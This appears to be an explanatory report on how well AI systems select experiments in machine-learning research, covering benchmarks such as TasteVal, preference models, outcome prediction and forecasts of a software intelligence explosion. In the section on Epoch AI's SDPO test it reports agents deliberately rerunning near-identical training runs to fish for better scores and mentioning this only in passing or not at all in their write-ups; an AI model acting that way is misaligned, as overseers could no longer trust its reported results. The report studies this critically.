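| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own candidates | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Every candidate starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
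| Operators work in a single step | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Reliable scoring mattered most of the three features that the team removed. Without it, 48 more hours of experiments brought no improvement. Building on earlier candidates mattered more as the search went on, while letting the language model test and correct its work within one step helped most at the beginning.

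Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that noise may have hidden the benefit of better search rules in the earlier study. Their own test does not settle this, because it compares evolution against a baseline with no feedback rather than against a greedy rule. Good selection may help only once the scores are reliable enough. Separately, Gideoni and colleagues found that several automated searches had picked ways of combining language-model answers that did well in three noisy evaluations but all turned out worse than a majority vote.

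Changing the language model saved the most computation. On the same hardware, the system did as well in three hours with Gemini 3.1 as it did in 24 hours with Gemini 3.0. That change alone cut experimental computation eightfold, not counting the computation used by the language model itself. *MARS* (2026) reports a similar effect for the original AIRA-dojo, whose share of medals rose from 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

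Better judgement about what to try explains only part of the eightfold saving, because a stronger model also writes better code and makes fewer errors. Some of the saving may also come from memory, since Toledo and colleagues caution that language models may have seen solutions to these old competitions during training. Still, it is a saving in real training runs for the same result, and the comparisons between FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve do not show one.

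## Predicting which experiment will work before running it

The closest counterpart in research to AlphaZero's value network is a language model that predicts the result of an experiment, or at least which of several experiments will do best. *TasteVal* (2026), which includes a test of this skill, points out that a researcher with such predictions can skip experiments whose results are predictable and use the computation for uncertain ones. Current models predict well enough to save some computation. In the most direct test, a research agent reached the same score about 1.6 times as fast. Predictions become much more accurate when the model can see the results of many similar experiments.

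### Choosing one of 15 candidates

The research agent AIRA-dojo normally writes one new program at a time and runs it. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a language model that compares several programs before any of them runs. Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. The agent picks an earlier program to build on, usually the best so far.
2. It writes 15 alternative versions without running them.
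3. The preference model compares the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament. For each pair, it reads the task, both plans and both programs, along with earlier programs and the scores they obtained. Its instructions are to prefer the version with better long-term prospects, even if that version still needs work.
4. The agent runs only the winner and records its score.

A second version of the preference model also runs pilot experiments before choosing. It spends about five minutes testing simplified versions of the candidates on the agent's graphics processor. When the agent is only fixing an error, the model chooses at random to save time.

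Foster and colleagues tested both versions on 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, a collection of problems from machine-learning papers. The agent had 24 hours per task on one H200, a high-end graphics processor, and the team repeated each task ten times. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had obtained on a task, and 1 matches the best published result. The same language model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote the programs and compared them, so the gains did not come from adding a stronger model.

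| How the agent chooses among the candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 | 1 |
| Preference model, reasoning only | 0.711 | 14.88 | 1.61 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.50 | 1.55 |
| Oracle selection by validation score | 0.748 | not given | not given |
| Oracle selection by test score | 0.759 | not given | not given |

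The version with pilots started slowly, because each round took longer, but it finished with the higher score.

The clock leaves out the time the language model spends reasoning. For the version without pilots, reasoning took 0.66 hours per run, and including it lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708. The preference models' advantage is small compared with the variation between runs. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either preference model beats a run without one about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals start barely above 50%. The speed-up is also measured against random choice among the agent's own proposals, so it doesn't show how the preference model compares with a human researcher.

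### What the oracle scores limit

For oracle selection, the team ran all 15 candidates in every round, kept the best, and counted only the best one's running time. With oracle selection using validation scores, the agent scored 0.748, 0.064 more than with random choice. The preference model with pilots achieved about 70% of that gain, and the one without pilots about 42%.

The oracle scores suggest that little remains to be gained from better judgement, but only when the agent always takes the candidate with the best immediate score from 15 written by one particular model. A better model could write better candidates, and the best candidate in a larger pool would probably score higher.

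Oracle selection also considers only immediate scores, so it would reject a program that scores badly now but would become the best after two more changes. Similarly, a chess player who always captures the most valuable piece would never sacrifice one. A preference model that predicted long-term prospects well could therefore beat the oracle. Better judgement could also help the agent decide which earlier program to build on, a choice that the experiment left unchanged.

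The oracle scores compare agents after equal time, so they don't set a limit on the speed-up either.

### Why longer pilot experiments do not pay

To measure the judgements themselves, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs on 40 other tasks. Both programs in a pair were modifications of the same parent. The correct choice in each pair was the program that led to the higher test score, counting any later programs built on it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

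Using reasoning alone, GPT-5 was right in 64.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each right in 67.4%. Accuracy rose to 69.4% when Opus weighed all three models' arguments. The test excluded pairs with nearly equal scores, which made it easier. On a similar set that included such pairs, GPT-5 was right in 59.0% of cases.

The three models were right 81.2% of the time when their reasoning cited at least five earlier scores, and 65.1% of the time when it cited none. Some of this difference may be because easier pairs had more relevant results to cite.

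Pilot experiments helped more than any change of model. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy with different time limits on the pilots, and how many pilots of each length would fit into 24 hours if the agent did nothing else.

| Time limit for pilots | Accuracy | Pilots in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No pilots | 64.7% | – |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% | 288 |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% | 48 |
| 4 hours | 84.0% | 6 |

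The first five minutes of a pilot add about 14 percentage points, and the remaining 235 add only 5.5. Time spent on pilots comes out of the same 24 hours as the full runs. If a full run takes an hour, a five-minute pilot makes each round 8% longer. A four-hour pilot makes it five times as long, so the agent would complete a fifth as many rounds in return for a slightly better choice in each. The team therefore used the five-minute limit in the full test.

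A pilot is useful only if it keeps the features that decide the result. Pilots on all the training data predicted better than pilots on a sample of it. Predictions were much worse when pilots left out the schedule for changing the learning rate, because the candidates often depended on that schedule. The model also tended to stop experimenting too early, so the team told the model it had 45 minutes when it actually had five.

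### From accuracy to savings

Picking the better of two programs does not require predicting how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the new score after each of 269 changes to programs for eight Kaggle competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13.

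All five models underestimated large effects. Accuracy also varied between tasks, with Opus 5.5 reaching an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another. The researchers had asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than they would be on a researcher's shortlist.

If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, √R² is 70%. The table uses the same assumption to give a saving factor, which is the number of randomly chosen ideas a researcher would have to run, keeping the best, to do as well on average as running only the top-ranked idea.

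| Ideas in the pool | Kimi K3 (R² = 0.13) | Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 100 | 3 | 16 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 53 | 1,000 |

A model that explains half of the variation achieves much less than half of the possible saving in a large pool, because the best ideas are rare and hard to distinguish from good ones. To save 500 runs out of 1,000 possible ones, a model would need to explain about 88% of the variation. A thousandfold saving like the one in chess therefore requires nearly perfect prediction and a very large pool. The calculation also assumes that the model judges unusual ideas as accurately as ordinary ones.

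Even these factors may not carry over to a whole search. Under the same assumption, a pairwise accuracy of 67% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the candidate ranked first of 15 should do about as well as the best of three random runs. But the agent in the AIRS-Bench test was only 1.6 times as fast. Its smaller language model may have judged less accurately, and the 67% is an overestimate because it excludes near-ties. Feedback also limits the savings from better choices, because a poor candidate wastes only one run.

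### Learning from past experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much past results help. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including pretraining small language models, teaching models mathematics and code, and making a finished model run faster. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

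Each setting has a fixed starting point, called the reference, and each experiment changes something about the reference. A language model reads a description of the setting and the proposed change, then predicts the median gain over the reference. The true gain should be equally likely to fall above or below this prediction. The main tests used Claude Opus 5 without further training. To give it experience, the researchers put records of earlier experiments into its input.

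They then tested whether these predictions lead to better choices:

1. They divided experiments whose results the model had not seen into groups of 16.
2. The model predicted the gain of each, and they selected the three with the highest predictions.
3. They subtracted the best gain among those three from the best gain in the group. This shortfall is zero if the selection includes the best experiment.

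They repeated this for 200 random divisions into groups. The table gives the average shortfall as a percentage of the shortfall from random choice, so lower is better. Nearest neighbour and ridge regression are standard statistical methods applied to the same records.

| Setting | Language model without records | Nearest neighbour | Ridge regression | Language model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
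| Pretraining (OLMo3-100M) | 21% | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| Pretraining a diffusion model | 29% | 16% | 50% | 4% |
| Mathematics training | 55% | 47% | 52% | 33% |
| Code training | 53% | 51% | 37% | 20% |
| Running a model faster | 84% | 38% | 48% | 59% |

The language model was better than random choice even without records, and the records reduced its shortfall by 58% on average. With records, it beat both statistical methods in every setting except the last.

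The lowest percentages are less impressive than they look. In the first setting, the remaining shortfall was 0.0007 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error), while repeated runs of the reference had a standard deviation of 0.005. With differences this small, which of the top experiments measures best is largely a matter of chance.

Some of the experience carried over between settings. Wang and colleagues tested a language model's predictions for five ways of pretraining a small language model. For each one, they gave the predicting model only the 244 records from the other four. Its average shortfall fell by 52%, though the records didn't help in one of the five settings. Nearest neighbour did worse than random choice in the Nanochat setting. For example, it predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat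 already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Even without records, the language model had predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035.

These results show transfer between different designs of roughly the same size, from about 100 to 200 million parameters. They don't show whether a model can use small experiments to predict the results of much larger ones, an ability that would do the most to reduce the compute needed to confirm results.

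The researchers also simulated a longer project in the first setting. In each of eight rounds, 16 new experiments became available, and the model selected three and learned from the results. After 24 experiments, the best gain was 15.8% larger when the model started with 244 records from the same setting than when it started with none. Starting with records from other settings made it 11.6% larger. The advantage is moderate partly because a model that starts without records soon collects its own.

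Scoring 16 candidates with Opus 5 costs about $6.30, and a typical experiment uses about $127 of computing time, so prediction adds less than 2% to the cost of running three experiments. A laboratory that did not already have the records would spend far more on obtaining them than on the predictions.

Records of earlier experiments mattered more than the choice of model. Without them, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 across 13 language models. With them, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. This supports Sourbut's argument that research taste comes mostly from experiments in the field. It also means that a more intelligent system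 would not necessarily choose experiments much better without the results of earlier ones.

Another way to use experience is to train a model on it. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on logs from nearly 500,000 runs of machine-learning programs. Given a new program, the model predicts what the computer would print, including error messages, the training log and the final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models without this training. The new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would do on an unfamiliar problem.

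Ko and colleagues let an agent use this learned simulator to compare four candidate programs at each step. The agent ran the chosen program only if the prediction was uncertain or indicated a new best score. With the same 12-hour limit, the agent's average result was up to 22.1% better than without the simulator, and it spent less time running programs.

### Predicting which research idea wins

Most of these tests concern small changes to existing code. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests predictions about whole research ideas, such as two methods of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The pairs of ideas came from published papers that had compared them on at least three benchmarks, and a predictor had to say which idea won on more benchmarks.

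Their system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and able to search for earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Models without this training scored around 50%, which the researchers describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because each model had to answer twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and a changed answer counted as wrong. Random guessing on each answer would score only 25%.

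For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. They worked on topics they knew and spent about nine minutes per pair.

| Who predicted | Accuracy on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 64.4% |

The system beat the majority by seven pairs and the best experts by only two, but the researchers identified those experts using the same 45 pairs, which inflates the experts' score. People who spend longer on a choice, or who choose among ideas for their own project, may do better. Still, the result suggests that human judgement leaves considerable room for improvement.

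Published papers may contain hints about which idea won, so the researchers tested whether the system relied on several of them. It was about equally accurate whether or not the newer idea was better, and its predictions mostly stayed the same when the researchers added the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas. It was somewhat less accurate when the simpler or less specialised idea won.

The team also tested the system on 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods, and it was right on 21, or 63.6%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence. But each correct prediction could be valuable, because implementing one of these ideas had taken a researcher 103 hours on average.

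*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training match or outperform the leading general models. It does not establish how much effort a researcher would save by using such a model to draw up a shortlist.

### Agreement with experts

For some research, no score can settle which proposal was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, therefore measured whether models agree with experienced researchers about AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

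At first, a researcher's preference matched a colleague's only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that the disagreements discussed often had simple causes, such as one person misreading the proposal, but also came from different expectations about whether a technique would work. They kept only pairs on which a researcher was very confident after the discussion and gave ratings at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree 77% of the time.

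Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the other 18 models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but did much worse on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

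A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web.

Agreeing with experts is a different skill from predicting results. The experts in the study of research ideas did no better than chance as a group, so a model that reproduced their votes exactly would not have reduced the number of experiments needed. A model could also predict every score correctly and still choose questions that nobody needs answered. TASTE comes closer to measuring how well a model chooses questions, but it cannot show that a model has better taste than the researchers, because every disagreement counts against the model.

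*TastyBench*, published in December 2025 by Parv Mahajan and two colleagues, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations, rather than by expert opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short descriptions of the methods, without the results, and compared the papers two at a time. All three models predicted the ranking poorly.

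Citations also reflect how famous the authors are and how much computation they had access to. *TastyBench* has no human scores for comparison. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations and reported methods that worked, so the test could not show whether a model can recognise an experiment that will fail.

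## Whole research projects completed with less computation

Predicting results well can make individual runs unnecessary, but a research project also requires designing a series of experiments, interpreting each result and deciding when to drop an idea. *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, compares how much computation AI systems and human experts need to do all of this. By its measure, the best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. In two other studies, which gave AI systems less guidance, the systems fell far short of what human researchers had achieved.

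### A researcher who never writes code

The benchmark has eight tasks, including choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the solutions in advance, but they describe a similar, unused task. It supplies about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The researcher must select 500 million of them to train a small language model that predicts text well in all nine languages. The pool contains nearly 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A first experiment might give every language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Later experiments might filter out menus and spam or change the shares.

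The model being tested acts only as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so being a better programmer doesn't help a Researcher. Another model rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, and a separate one blocks reports that contain research advice. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first. Within the 120 hours, the Researcher can think for as long as it likes.

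The 24 human experts worked with the same Coder under the same limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of the 20 AI models attempted every task six times, and its score is the average of those runs. The benchmark therefore compares a model's typical run with the best of about three experts.

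### How the compute multiplier works

Suppose the best expert finishes a task with a certain score after 40 hours of processor time, and a model passes that score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. In general, the calculation for each run has three steps:

1. The lower of the two final scores becomes the target.
2. The stronger run counts as having used the hours it took to reach the target, and the weaker run as having used all 40.
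3. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's.

If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, and the expert had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers across runs and tasks.

Measuring a model directly against the experts works badly when the model is far from human level, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale. The trend hardly changes if every model is measured directly against the experts instead.

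The second step counts all 40 hours for the weaker run even if it stopped improving after 25, which exaggerates the difference between the runs. This does not seem to matter much, because when the researchers cut all the runs short, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every limit from 10 hours upwards.

Each run has one processor and carries out one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean that half as many processors would reach that score in the same time, because a researcher who runs experiments in parallel has fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

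### The models' results

The table shows some of the models. The third column gives the quality of the final result after all 40 hours, on a scale where 0 is a weak starting solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
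| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 | 49 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose entire interval is above 1. Its multiplier is the first result so far that compares AI with good human researchers and is based on computation rather than trials. It is much closer to the small savings from NNUE and the preference models than to the thousandfold gap in chess.

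Opus 5.5 also proposed half as many experiments as the best experts, but this count is a weak measure of efficiency because one experiment can contain several training runs. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to combine several runs in one experiment.

The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The recent doubling time stays between 2.5 and 3.0 months under a range of alternative analyses. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any single model, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects all the models alike.

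The final scores have instead doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace in December 2025. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold and the final score threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose by only about 60%.

The two measures could differ because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 to reach 1. A model that scores about 5% more than the expert at every point reaches 1 after 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2. A small improvement in judgement can therefore double the multiplier once models are close to the experts' level. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may have come from models reaching the scores at which experts progress slowly, rather than from judgement improving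 faster.

A laboratory that only wants to match what an expert would have achieved still saves computation. If it wants the best possible result from the same 40 hours, it gets a final score 14% higher.

### Differences between tasks

The multipliers for single tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so an average of 2.3 does not mean that a laboratory would save a factor of 2.3 overall. Suppose a model needs a tenth of the expert's computation on one task and 1.9 times as much on another. The geometric mean of its multipliers, 10 and 0.53, is 2.3. If the expert needs 40 hours for each task, the model needs 4 hours for the first and 76 for the second, so both use 80 hours in total.

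A laboratory that knew which task suited the model could give the model the first task and leave the second to the expert. The total would fall to 44 hours, a saving factor of 1.8. These numbers are invented, and the real saving depends on how the multipliers vary between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn don't publish the multipliers for each task. When they vary widely, it is valuable to know in advance where a model's judgement is good.

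### What the models do well and badly

More thinking seems to help. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient, though the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement, and the total cost rose by 53%. In these runs the model read more widely, often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

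Wang and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely improved a model's predictions of experimental results. If extra reasoning does improve whole projects, the benefit may come from better designs and from stopping bad runs sooner. Such an improvement would also fit Sourbut's view that thought can partly replace experiments, but the data are too uncertain to show how quickly the benefit runs out.

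On tasks this small, the language models cost more than the experiments. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Of that, $100 was for 40 hours of processor time, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, and nearly all the rest was for language models, including the Coder.

The benchmark also tests how well models predict scores. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict each one's score from its description and the results so far. They divided the error by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score will stay the same gives an error of 0.608. A perfect predictor would still have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models' errors are about halfway between the two.

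This error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, an eighth of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction. If the fitted trend continues, models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030. Because the improvement has been steady, better prediction probably does not explain why the compute multiplier began to rise much faster.

Fable 5.1 is weak at judging noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through a run. Its multiplier was still above 1, which suggests that a model could save more computation if it learned the experts' habits. This weakness may also have mattered less on these tasks, because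 Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise.

They also tested how much the models depend on a clear score. On four of the tasks, they hid the scoring rule and the validation data and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the score when they worked, so the models' multipliers might be higher if it were hidden from the experts too.

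Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, but scores on that data often predicted the true score poorly. Researchers usually have to build their own tests outside benchmarks too, so building good ones may matter as much as choosing the experiments.

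A last analysis asked whether the models had any new ideas. A language model with web access sorted 540 of their final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned** submissions follow a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed** ones combine known components in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified** ones change the structure of at least one component.
- **Invented** ones contain a component that does not exist in the literature.

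None of the 540 was invented, nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. But the experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent something useful, or the tasks may not require it. Either way, the multiplier measures how efficiently a researcher adapts and combines known methods, and provides no evidence about findings that need a new method.

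### Why the figure may be too high or too low

Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons why 2.3 may overstate the saving in a real laboratory. They chose tasks whose results are easy to check, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Every task fits on one processor and requires no coordination with other researchers. The benchmark also gives the Researcher a problem that someone has already judged worth solving. Choosing such problems is a separate skill, and the models that Baig and colleagues tested still judged research proposals worse than people did.

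In other ways, the results may understate what AI can do. The human experts' runs cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, or about thirty times as much as Opus 5.5's. With an equal budget, the model could think for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find instructions and tools that would improve the models' results, and AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for this skill.

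They also checked whether using a separate Coder held the models back. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did its own coding and 0.84 with the Coder, a difference well within the noise. Working alone, it carried out about three times as many training runs without becoming more efficient.

Researchers now work with AI, so an expert who could discuss each experiment with Opus 5.5 would be a more realistic human baseline than one who could not. That expert would probably do better, so the model's advantage would be smaller.

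In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants working with AI had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This saved people's time rather than computation.

### Rediscovering a recent method

Epoch AI tested whether models can invent methods, which *TasteVal* did not find them doing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gives a model the aim of a recent paper it has never seen and compares the model's best method with the paper's. The agents had no internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times as much as a run in *TasteVal*.

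The paper was *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning, it usually receives only a single score for each attempt, such as pass or fail. But the computer often also returns an error message that explains what went wrong. The paper's method, SDPO, turns these messages into a detailed training signal without needing a second model as a teacher. The model learns more from each attempt, much as KataGo learned more from each game by learning who owned each point on the board.

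GPT-5.6 Sol found a method that, on a generous reading, achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The method also slowed training, and after correcting for this, Owen and Bye credit it with 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning shows that this was deliberate. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns at all. If people have to repeat an AI system's experiments before they can believe its results, the extra runs reduce the computation it saved by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* avoids the need for these extra runs by scoring every submission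 on data that the Researcher never sees.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several experiments went badly. The idea was good, so the poor results must have come from how Fable 5.1 implemented or tested it. Models with prior knowledge of the method or access to the paper still fell short of the original result.

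Better selection can save only part of a research project's computation. Making the right idea work can still take many runs, whereas a chess program only has to play the move it picks. The early failures of a good idea look just like those of a bad one, so a system with sound judgement would need enough confidence in the idea to continue.

The test is hard in some respects, because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, and many human projects with the same aim and budget would have failed. It also covers only one method. Owen and Bye don't say how much computation SDPO's inventors used, so the result can't be expressed as a compute multiplier. Even if they did, no saving could be calculated for an agent that never reaches the finding, however few experiments it runs.

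### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave the central question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles what a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using language models, and processor time for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

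They rejected both, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those that the human authors had started with. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped each one when they saw no effect. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so they discarded the best ones first and were left with the weakest.

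The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six measures of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that no such measure could. One of the human authors called that conclusion a huge leap.

Testing ideas with small experiments saves computation only if the tests are good enough to detect a good idea. If a test detects a real effect one time in five, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will drop four out of five good ideas. AlphaZero's search has some protection against this mistake because it returns to moves it has neglected, whereas these agents rarely returned to ideas they had dropped.

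Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They repeatedly consulted an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same faults that the human authors found later. The agents responded by adding qualifications to their claims instead of changing the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues think this gap between judging research and producing it could help in training better agents. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

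The study is small, with only two questions, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's answer to a problem they had solved in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They have not yet published results for stronger models such as Opus 5.5.

Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, came close to the best experts in *TasteVal*, with a multiplier of 0.84 and an equal final score. There it received a reliable score after each submission and could not stop before its budget ran out. Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer and whether they had found one, both of which the rules determine in a game.

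## What forecasts of AI progress assume about better experiment selection

Forecasts of how fast AI could improve depend on an estimate of how much a laboratory can learn from a fixed stock of chips. Better experiment selection lets the laboratory learn more, and until recently forecasters relied on expert judgement to estimate how much more. *TasteVal* instead put a measured growth rate into one forecast, which made the expected arrival of superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work) more than a year and a half earlier.

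The dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. If progress depends on experiments, and chips limit how many can be run, a shortage of chips could end the acceleration early.

### A production function with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine to produce an output with this formula:

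Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computation available for experiments, and L is the amount of research work done by people or AI systems. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The number α sets the weight of computation, and ρ sets how easily computation and research work can replace each other.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). For α = 0.5, this ceiling is about 6 when ρ = −0.4 and 32 when ρ = −0.2.

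| ρ | Pace with 10 times the research work | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

The first column varies very little, so a laboratory with ten times as much research work as today could not easily tell from its own progress which ceiling it was approaching.

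The formula has no separate term for judgement, so a forecaster has to decide where to include it. Suppose ρ = −0.4, AI has already raised research work a thousandfold, and judgement then becomes ten times better.

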